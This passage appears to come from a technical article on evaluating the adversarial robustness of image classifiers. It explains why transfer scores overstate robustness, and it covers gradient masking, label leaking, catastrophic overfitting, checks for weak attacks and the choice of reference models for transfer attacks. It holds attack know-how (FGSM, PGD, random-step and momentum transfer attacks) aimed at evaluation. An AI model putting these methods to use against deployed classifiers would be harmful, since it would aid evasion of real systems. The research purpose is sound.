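|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – | – |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | – |

The overstatement is large here. Seven steps of PGD on the target's own gradients lowered its accuracy by 37.3 percentage points. Seven steps on the gradients of the copy trained on clean images, which has the role of the base model in the basic test, lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 points.

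The second copy serves as a control because it has the same design and training as the target. If an evaluator ran the basic test with one of these two networks as the reference and the other as the target, the reference would score about 50% and the target about 64%. The gap would be 14 points, or 32 with the Carlini–Wagner loss, even though the two models' training differed only by chance.

Success against the reference model also poorly predicts success against the target. With the target's own gradients, the Carlini–Wagner loss and 20-step PGD performed within a point of each other. But when the perturbations were made using the second copy, the Carlini–Wagner attack was 14.5 points weaker than seven-step PGD.

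The transfer score was 86.0%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%, so the transfer score overstated robustness by at least 40.2 points. Researchers have since developed stronger attacks, but a stronger white-box attack could only widen this gap.

### What the gap between two models is made of

Let $A(m \mid r)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on images made with the gradients of model $r$. The basic test reports $A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{base}) - A(\mathrm{base} \mid \mathrm{base})$. Adding and subtracting $A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{adv})$ splits this gap into two parts:

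$$\underbrace{A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{adv}) - A(\mathrm{base} \mid \mathrm{base})}_{\text{each model under its own attack}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{base}) - A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{adv})}_{\text{effect of the weaker attack}}.$$

Only the first part compares like with like. The basic test can't separate them, because it never measures $A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{adv})$.

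Mądry and colleagues measured all three accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks of two sizes, "simple" and "wide". They trained each size on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images. The next table shows results for seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels. The base model is always the network of the same size trained on clean images.

| Adversarially trained model | Base model, own images | Adversarially trained model, base model's images | Adversarially trained model, own images | Gap in the basic test | Gap under own attacks |
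|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 1.2% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 65.1 | −1.2 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 1.2% | 78.1% | 47.1% | 76.9 | 45.9 |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 4.1% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 52.4 | −4.1 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 4.1% | 86.0% | 50.0% | 81.9 | 45.9 |

The FGSM-trained networks are the most worrying cases. The simple one gets every image wrong under a PGD attack made for it, yet in the basic test it would beat the base model by 65 points, which most readers would take as a clear success for adversarial training. The basic test would also place it only 12 points behind the PGD-trained network of the same size, when the gap under this PGD attack is 47 points.

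Adversarial training did help the PGD-trained networks, but by less than the weaker attack suggests. The attack's weakness accounts for about 31 of the 77 points of improvement measured for the simple network, and about 36 of the 82 for the wide one.

A stronger attack algorithm can make the comparison less fair. With FGSM on the wide networks, the base model would have scored 32.7% on its own images. The PGD-trained model scored 85.6% on FGSM images from a base model and 56.1% on its own, so the base model's images would overstate its robustness by 29.5 points, compared with 36 under PGD. Extra steps follow the curves of the reference model's loss more closely, which helps only if the target's loss curves in a similar way. Moving from FGSM to PGD lowered the transfer score between two wide networks trained on clean images from 21.3% to 0.0%, but had no effect against the PGD-trained network.

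That 0.0% is lower than the 4.1% that the wide base model scored under its own seven-step attack, so a transferred attack can occasionally be stronger than a white-box one. The MNIST results show a smaller gap in the same direction, with 95.4% accuracy on FGSM images from a different architecture and 95.6% under white-box FGSM. The inequality derived above holds for the straight-line approximation, but real losses are curved and real searches are imperfect. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box ones, because the opposite result suggests that the white-box attack is weak.

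### When a transfer score mostly repeats clean accuracy

A second set of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on an original image and on a perturbed version of it. They compared a TRADES model with a model trained using their own reimplementation of PGD training on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD and a budget of 0.031, about 8 grey levels.

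| Target model | Clean images | Images from a base model | Images from the other adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 88.64% | 87.60% | 70.14% |
| PGD-trained | 85.49% | 84.39% | 66.00% |

The same TRADES model scored 49.14% under 20-step PGD with its own gradients. The base model's images therefore overstated its robust accuracy by at least 38 points, and the PGD-trained model's images by at least 21. The overstatement was much smaller on MNIST, where a TRADES model scored 97.63% on a base model's images and 96.07% on images made for it, or 95.60% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps.

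On the images perturbed for the base model, TRADES led the other model by 3.21 points, but it already led by 3.15 points on clean images. The transferred attack lowered TRADES's accuracy by 1.04 points and the other model's by 1.10, so the ranking essentially reflected clean accuracy. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, so an attack that barely harms either model will favour the one that lost less clean accuracy.

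Zhang and colleagues provide an example of such a reversal, although with a weak white-box attack and not a transferred one. They trained a second TRADES model with six times the weight on the penalty. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92%, but it scored 56.61% under PGD, 7 points more than the first model. Under the weak attack, an older one based on the L-BFGS optimiser, the second model scored 81.58% and the first 84.41%, the same order as on clean images. The first model would probably also have scored higher on images perturbed for a base model, since it scored 87.60% on them and the second model scored less than that even on clean images.

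The last column of the table has a different problem, because each model was tested on images perturbed using the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TRADES models are more robust to transferred attacks and also produce stronger ones. Either claim alone could explain why the PGD-trained model scored 66.00% and the TRADES model 70.14%, so these scores can't establish both. Most of the difference comes from clean accuracy anyway, since the attacks lowered accuracy by 19.49 points for the PGD-trained model and 18.50 for the TRADES model.

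### Changing the reference can change the winner

Accuracy on shared adversarial images doesn't measure robustness, because the ranking of the models depends on which model's gradients produced the images. In results from Mądry and colleagues, the ranking reversed when the source model changed. On PGD images from a wide base model, another wide base model scored 0.0% and the wide PGD-trained model scored 86.0%. On images from a wide PGD-trained model, the base model scored 79.7% and a separately trained PGD model scored 64.2%.

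The second result wrongly implies that ordinary training gives the more robust network, by 15.5 points. The base model had already scored 0.0% on other images within the same budget, and no model can be less robust than that. Both comparisons took their gradients from a third network, but this doesn't make the test neutral, because that network may resemble one target more than the other.

The same reversal appears in recent work with larger images and newer architectures. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested 16 ImageNet classifiers: eight architectures, each with and without adversarial training. They made the perturbed images with eight smaller models, half of them adversarially trained, so they never attacked a target with its own gradients. The perturbation budget was 16 grey levels. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from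 a black image to the real one, and is designed to transfer well between architectures. Each figure below is a mean over 32 pairs of models on 2,000 images.

| Reference models | Ordinarily trained targets | Adversarially trained targets | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 32.88% | 48.09% | Adversarially trained, by 15.21 points |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% | Ordinarily trained, by 13.42 points |

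An evaluator would recommend adversarial training based on the first row alone but advise against it based on the second. Neither row is enough to determine which group is more robust, because every figure is an upper bound that could be well above the true value. Differences in clean accuracy may also affect the comparison across a row, but they can't explain the change down a column, where the targets and the original images stay the same. For the adversarially trained targets, replacing the reference models lowered accuracy by 35 points.

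Awad and colleagues emphasise instead that adversarially trained models produce perturbations that are effective against other models. In their experiments, these perturbations were more effective than those from the other reference models against both groups of targets. In the older CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, images perturbed using PGD-trained networks did little harm to base models. The two studies differ in dataset, budget, attack and architecture, so it's hard to say which difference causes the disagreement. Because of this disagreement, no standard correction can turn a transfer score into an estimate of robust accuracy.

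### "But every model sees the same images"

An obvious argument for the basic test is that it treats all models alike, because every model receives the same files. Carlini and colleagues might seem to support this argument, since they warn against comparing defences tested under different attacks, particularly if one of the attacks is weak.

Each model gets the same original images, labels, budget, valid range and perturbed pixel values, but those pixel values are not equally harmful to every model. In terms of the ratio $r$, a one-step attack does 100% of the available first-order harm to the reference model, by construction, and usually much less to any other. The warning from Carlini and colleagues therefore counts against sharing images between models. An attack is a procedure that takes a model as its input, and running the same procedure on two models normally produces two different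 sets of images. If the evaluator runs it on one model and reuses the output, the second model is tested only on images made to attack the first.

Adversarial perturbations made for one model are designed to make that model misclassify images. If a second model is tested on the same perturbed images, it will probably make fewer errors because the perturbations weren't designed against it. Its higher accuracy is therefore little evidence that it is more robust than the first model.

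Testing several classifiers on the same perturbed images is fair when no model was used to choose the perturbations. Added fog or random noise, for example, isn't tailored to any of the classifiers under test. Using a model's gradients to choose the perturbations makes the comparison unfair, because the images are then tailored to that model.

Attacking each model separately, like using shared perturbed images, allows an image-by-image comparison, which reduces the effect of chance. The evaluator starts from the same test images for every model and can record which of them each model still classifies correctly after the attack.

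Another argument for using transferred perturbations is based on security and assumes that the attacker knows only the base model. Carlini and colleagues are critical of studying attackers who are unaware of a defence. They call resistance to such attackers a bare minimum that doesn't suggest the defence will withstand others. A real attacker may have access to only a substitute model, and a transfer test is then the right one, but its result applies to that attacker and doesn't measure the model's worst-case robustness.

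Benchmarks of transfer attacks have their own reason to separate white-box scores from transfer scores. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses 18 models as references and excludes all of them from the targets to keep white-box scores out of the results, whereas the basic test mixes both kinds of score.

### The 95.10% again

TensorFlow's MNIST tutorial doesn't report $A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{adv})$, the adversarially trained model's accuracy on images perturbed using its own gradients. It could be close to the 95.10% the model scored on the base model's images, since one-step attacks on the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues gave nearly the same score whichever model supplied the gradients. The logged loss also allows a value as low as about 72%, which would make the gap between the two models under their own one-step attacks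 about 20 points instead of 43.61. Neither figure covers attacks with more steps. The tutorial's second model was trained on one-step perturbations, as were the CIFAR-10 networks that scored 66.3% and 56.5% on a base model's images and 0.0% under their own PGD attacks. The tutorial's model may well do better under PGD, because digits are an easier task and its training differs in other ways, but a score of 95.10% on another model's images can't rule out a similar failure.

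## When a model's own gradients give weak attacks

Scoring each model on images made with its own gradients removes the bias of the basic test only if those gradients lead to harmful perturbations. Under gradient masking, such perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Replacing the transfer score with an own-gradient score can then overstate the model's robustness even more.

### How training can weaken the attack

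When a developer trains a model on FGSM images only, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)\Big].$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear in both the loss and the attack. Training can therefore achieve a low loss either by making every allowed perturbation harmless or by changing the loss surface near each image so that FGSM chooses a harmless perturbation even though harmful ones exist. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum, because a sufficiently flexible network can reach the same low training loss without becoming robust.

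The bend can be tiny. Suppose a model's score depends on how far one pixel has moved from its original value, $z = 0.5 + 6t$, and the correct answer is "yes", which requires a positive score. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM darkens the pixel to $t = -0.1$, the score falls to −0.1 and the model is wrong. Now add a ripple:

$$z = 0.5 + 6t - 0.1\sin(100t).$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.1, but at $t = 0$ it has a slope of −10, which outweighs the original slope of 6. FGSM now lightens the pixel, and the score rises to 1.15. The model is more confident than before the attack, although darkening the pixel by 0.1 would still fool it.

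PGD can get stuck here too. With steps of 0.02 and no random start, its first step lightens the pixel. The slope is reversed there, so the next step returns to the original image, and the cycle repeats. A random first step of 0.05 gets past the ripple, because the gradient points the right way at both $t = 0.05$ and $t = -0.05$. A gradient step of 0.05 then completes the attack if the random step darkened the pixel, but only returns to the original image if the random step lightened it. The combination works half the time, while FGSM never works.

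### A transfer matrix for ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on one-step perturbations of ImageNet photographs. The network resisted one-step attacks well, but iterative attacks still broke it. Images made by iterative attacks on one network rarely fooled another, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that their network had some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

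Tramèr and colleagues tested that conclusion with five networks, 10,000 random test images and a budget of 16/256. Their attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the table below, rows are targets, columns are reference models, and entries are error rates in per cent. "IR" is Inception-ResNet v2, and "adv" marks the adversarially trained networks.

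| Target | v4 | v3 | v3-adv | IR | IR-adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | **60.2** | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| v3 | 43.8 | **69.6** | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| v3-adv | 36.3 | 35.6 | **26.6** | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| IR | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | **50.7** | 31.9 |
| IR-adv | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | **21.4** |

The white-box error rates, on the diagonal, are the highest in their rows for the three ordinarily trained networks, as expected, but the lowest for both adversarially trained networks. The v3-adv network misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. Attacks using its own gradients raised that error by about 5 percentage points, while images made for Inception v4 raised it by about 14.

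To get past the bend in the loss, Tramèr and colleagues put a random step before the gradient step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha s, \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\big),$$

where each entry of $s$ is +1 or −1 at random. This is the FGSM form. The Step-LL form lowers the loss for the least likely class instead. They set $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, so before clipping every pixel value either moves by the full $\varepsilon$ or ends up where it began. The attack still computes only one gradient.

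| Target | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| v3-adv | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| IR | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| IR-adv | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step strengthens the attack on every network, but it adds 38.2 points for v3-adv and at most 10.4 for the ordinary networks. Against v3-adv it also beats an attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than one along the network's own gradient.

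A single gradient predicted the loss further from the image less well on v3-adv than on the ordinary v3 network. Step-LL reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found on v3-adv, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. Flatness doesn't explain the weaker attack, because the average gradient of v3-adv was longer (0.17 against 0.10).

The measured benefit of adversarial training depends on the attack. Under each network's own one-step attack, v3-adv's error rate was 43.0 percentage points lower than v3's. The gap was 15.2 points with the random step and 10.4 points under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. In the iterative tests by Kurakin and colleagues, where the attack again aims at the least likely class, accuracy at a budget of 16 grey levels was 1.5% with adversarial training and 0.7% without it.

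Tramèr and colleagues also tried a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks whose gradients the model can't influence. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst transferred error from 40.8% to about 34%, and Step-LL again reached 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss. The new networks still did about as badly as v3-adv against iterative and random-step attacks that used their own gradients, so removing much of the masking did not make them robust.

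### The same effect on digits

The MNIST experiments in the same paper are the closest to the TensorFlow example. Tramèr and colleagues trained several small networks on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and attacked them at the same budget. The table gives error rates for the adversarially trained networks. On clean images, the error rate was 2.6% for D and 0.8% to 1.0% for A, B and C.

| Network | Own FGSM | Random step, then own FGSM | Worst transferred FGSM |
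|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 2.2 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 11.6 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| B without input dropout | 4.3 | 40.6 | 17.9 |
| C, convolutional | 3.7 | 17.1 | 29.3 |
| D, fully connected | 25.5 | 47.5 | 32.1 |

Network C would score 96.3% on FGSM images made with its own gradients, which looks excellent for a perturbation budget this large. Its accuracy falls to 70.7% on adversarial images made for network B.

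Network B is the exception. Its input dropout removes random pixels during training, which probably varies the perturbations enough to make the degenerate solution harder to reach. Without dropout, the same design is one of the clearest cases of masking in the table. But adding input dropout to the other networks helped only marginally.

The adversarially regularised model in TensorFlow's tutorial is also a small convolutional network, so a high score under its own FGSM attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The random-step version of FGSM needs no more gradient computations and is a better minimum test. PGD is better still. When Tramèr and colleagues trained network A on random-step images, it scored over 90% on such images but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

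### Label leaking

Training on FGSM images can also produce a model that is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network this way, and it reached 76.6% accuracy on clean photographs and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8 grey levels. An effective attack would not raise accuracy, so the higher score is evidence that the attack is weak.

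Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that FGSM uses the true label and changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the perturbation carries information about the label. In a two-class linear model, for example, FGSM subtracts the pattern $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ from every "yes" image and adds it to every "no" image. A network that learned to detect this pattern could determine the label from it and ignore the rest of the image. They count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies the image made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding one made without it.

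In their experiments, label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. The effect was small on MNIST, where the adversarially trained classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked no more than 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to hide the attack's damage at most budgets.

Label leaking can't fully explain the rise in accuracy, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise when the attack never used the true label. The paper also found that at small budgets, the gradients at the clean and the perturbed image were slightly negatively correlated. This suggests another cause, since a step that should have raised the loss could lower it, as in the ripple example. Tramèr and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with predicted labels to avoid leaking, but most of those networks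 still masked their gradients.

Kurakin and colleagues advise against using the true label in training and in one-step evaluations, which qualifies the earlier advice to use it. For a model trained on one-step images, it is safest to run FGSM with both labels and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. For PGD, the true label remains the natural choice.

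### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM may be robust for many epochs and then suddenly lose its robustness, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), within a few epochs accuracy under multi-step attacks typically falls to about zero while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. This may have happened to the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 0.0% under PGD.

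Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports that a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 went from 45% accuracy under ten-step PGD to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches and found that, between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning the two directions had become orthogonal.

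The developer can't see any of this in the training loss. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average to the collapsed network. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69–77% of its starting value. This is what one would expect if the robust and degenerate solutions satisfy the training objective about equally well.

A weak iterative attack can miss the collapse too. Under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% as ten-step accuracy collapsed. A pixel that starts at its original value can move at most 6/255 in three such steps, which is less than the 8/255 budget allows.

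Three papers give accounts of the cause that may well be compatible. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training perturbations already lower the loss before the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses nearly all the features it had shared across several classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the perturbation as a trigger that the network overfits to, which seems similar to label leaking.

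The proposed remedies include random starts, larger noise and step sizes that adapt during training. They help, but not reliably. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, FGSM training with random starts averages 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. Plain FGSM training gives 37.3% when the developer keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD score, so one-step training can produce real robustness if it stops in time.

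Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, though Pan points out that four runs can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high after the model had lost its robustness on the test images.

### Warning signs

An evaluator can detect many weak attacks by comparing scores whose order is known in advance. Carlini and colleagues list several such comparisons, and Gomes (2022) ran most of them on CIFAR-10 networks in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The entries below are accuracies in per cent, and budgets are in grey levels. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates a direction from the model's outputs on randomly perturbed images. The scores differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests about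 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 8 | FGSM, 16 | PGD, 8 | PGD, 16 | SPSA, 8 | AutoAttack, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| FGSM at 8, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| FGSM at 8, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM at 16 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
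| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

**A transfer or gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker. If SPSA leaves 2.0% accuracy and FGSM leaves 73.0%, FGSM is using a misleading gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since an average can hide a few images that only the black-box attack breaks. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images. If these find errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

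An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack because it has more chances to correct itself. When it does worse, Carlini and colleagues first suspect a problem with the iterative attack. Plotting the model's loss after each step will usually show whether the step size is too large. Networks whose gradients are masked by FGSM training tend to show the opposite pattern, with PGD far stronger than FGSM. That gap suggests masking but doesn't prove it, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in the same study had 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

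**A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed at 8 grey levels is also allowed at 16, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. Yet measured accuracy for the network trained with FGSM at 16 rises from 77.0% to 88.5%. A small rise under a one-step attack is weaker evidence that the gradients are at fault, because a long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues measured 27.2% at 8 grey levels and 29.5% at 16 on a network with no adversarial training.

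**A very large budget leaves accuracy above chance.** At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The model must give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. Any higher score means the attack has failed. If the perturbation size is unlimited, the attacker can replace each image with a picture of something else, and accuracy should reach zero.

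The last row of the table shows why an evaluator should run more than one of these checks. At a budget of 8, the accuracies under FGSM, PGD and SPSA are within three points of each other, but AutoAttack cuts accuracy to 39.0%. Changing the budget also reveals the problem. Doubling it lowers this network's accuracy under PGD by 3.5 points, compared with 21.5 for the PGD-trained network, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation still leaves 4.0% of the images correctly labelled.

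Gomes proposes the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations as a measure that takes less compute. It was about 0.72 for the PGD-trained network and 0.07 for the collapsed one, but it was also low, at 0.06, for the ordinary ResNet-18. A low value is therefore not enough to tell masked gradients from an ordinary curved loss.

### The basic test as a check

The basic test is useful for checking whether an attack made with the adversarially trained model's own gradients is too weak. The evaluator already has images made with the base model's gradients, so comparing $A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{base})$ with $A(\mathrm{adv} \mid \mathrm{adv})$ requires only one extra attack. If the adversarially trained model is clearly less accurate on the base model's images than on its own, its own attack is too weak to report. In the TensorFlow example, an own-gradient accuracy well above 95.10% would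 indicate this problem.

This check can show that a measured error rate is too low, but not by how much. Images made with Inception v4 raised the error of v3-adv from 26.6% to 36.3%, which showed that the lower figure was misleading, but the random-step attack then raised it to 64.8%. Even when images from another model cause fewer errors, as expected, the model's own gradients may still be unsound, because both attacks may be weak.

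The reference model also needs usable gradients. In the ImageNet matrix, Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on images made for v3, but only 31.1% on images made for v3-adv. Adding the random step makes the attack on v3-adv itself much stronger, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the resulting images transferred less well, and Inception v4's error rate fell to 23.2%. An ordinarily trained reference is usually safer. The basic test gives some evidence that TensorFlow's base model has usable gradients, because its own FGSM attack reduced its accuracy to 51.49%.

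## Choosing the reference model when transfer is the question

Images perturbed using another model's gradients are a poor measure of a target's worst case, but a shared set of them can be the right test for evaluators who want to know how well attacks transfer between models. The result depends heavily on which reference model they use to make the images.

### When a shared set is the right test

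A transfer test is most clearly appropriate when the attacker cannot see the target model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of someone who wants to get malware past a victim's detector but cannot query it. This attacker has to prepare the attack on a substitute and send it without first testing it on the target. A transfer test imitates that situation, so it supports a claim such as "the model kept 80% accuracy against this attack, made with this reference model at this budget, by an attacker who could not query the target". The claim doesn't cover an attacker who can send inputs, see the answers and adjust.

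A saved set is also useful for repeated checks, because scoring a saved image takes one pass through the network, while making one with 100-step PGD takes 100 gradient computations. A developer who retrains a classifier every week can score each version on the same files. If the new version mislabels images that the old one got right, it has become worse on those images, but if the score doesn't change, that shows only that the new version withstands old perturbations. The images have to stay out of the training data, because a model can learn to recognise them without becoming robust.

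Some studies are about transfer itself, for example whether two architectures share weaknesses or whether a new attack works on models it wasn't made for. Their claims concern a particular combination of reference model, attack and target model.

### Architecture and training data

An attack usually transfers better to models that resemble its reference. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its default reference is an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Images perturbed with a standard iterative attack fooled three other convolutional networks 37.4% to 57.9% of the time, but fooled four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, only 14.5% to 28.1% of the time.

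Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred strongly between models of the same family, for example from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 and from a small vision transformer to a larger one, even when both models had ordinary training. A reference model from the target's family therefore makes a harder test, and it represents an attacker who knows or has guessed the architecture.

Shared training data is easier to overlook. In most ImageNet studies, the reference and the target were trained on the same images. Suya and colleagues treat this as part of the attacker's knowledge, because someone who downloads a pretrained model benefits indirectly from its training data, even without having the images. They cite earlier work in which removing the overlap made attacks much less successful. An attack that transfers well between two public ImageNet models may therefore do little to a classifier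 trained on a hospital's private scans.

### One step or many, one model or several

The following success rates from Wang and colleagues are the percentages of perturbed images that each target mislabels. The iterative attacks take ten steps. The first four rows use ResNet-50 as the only reference. The last row uses four references, including VGG-16 and Inception-v3, so only the three right-hand columns in that row show transfer.

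| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| Momentum, four references | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 32.2 | 65.3 | 43.4 |

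Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the reference but lowered it on all twelve other targets in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra steps overfitting to details of the reference's loss that other models don't share. But extra steps improved transfer between the two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. Those networks had the same architecture, which may explain the difference.

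Momentum reduces the overfitting. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients,

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1},$$

and steps along the signs of $m_{t+1}$ instead of those of the current gradient $g_t$. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total survives each step. Directions that persist from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. MEF, the strongest of the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, also uses gradients from points around the current image to find a region where the loss is high throughout. A plausible reason why this helps is that another model's loss has its peaks in slightly different places, so an image on a narrow peak of the reference's loss may miss the target's.

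Using several references also makes it harder to overfit to one. Nine of the benchmark's targets (four transformers and five defences) were not references in either momentum run. On these nine, the mean success rate rises from 27.7% with one reference to 52.2% with four. The benchmark's own averages are higher (38.3% and 66.8%) because they include the references.

Even the weakest attacks have a success rate of about 40% against the adversarially trained target, but this rate includes images that the target already mislabelled before the attack. The perturbations probably didn't cause most of these failures. The lowest rate for this target under any untargeted attack is 38.4%, so its clean error is probably close to that, and FGSM may have added only a point or two.

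Changing the reference model hurt this target more than refining the attack did. DRA, which fine-tunes the reference so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images, reached 70.8%, while no attack in the benchmark's gradient-based or input-transformation groups exceeded 60.9%.

### Should the reference be adversarially trained?

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255. Nine attacks used only a reference model, two used reference models and queries to the target, and two used only queries. When the reference models were ordinarily trained, 11 of the 13 attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-50, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained one. Part of this difference comes from the choice of reference. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary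 WideResNet-101-2 reference with a robust model of the same architecture, most attacks became stronger against robust targets and weaker against the ordinary target.

The next table shows how many percentage points an attack gains or loses, on average, when an adversarially trained reference model replaces an ordinary one. The figures from Djilani and colleagues are changes in the attack's success rate, and those from Awad and colleagues are changes in the target's error rate.

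| Target | Djilani and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | −35.19 | +6.30 |
| Adversarially trained or otherwise defended | +6.42 | +34.93 |

The studies' results are consistent for defended targets but conflict for ordinary ones. Djilani and colleagues tested GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the reference model's internal connections. Its success rate fell from 49.36% to 17.95% against the ordinary ResNet-50 but rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L, one of the most robust targets.

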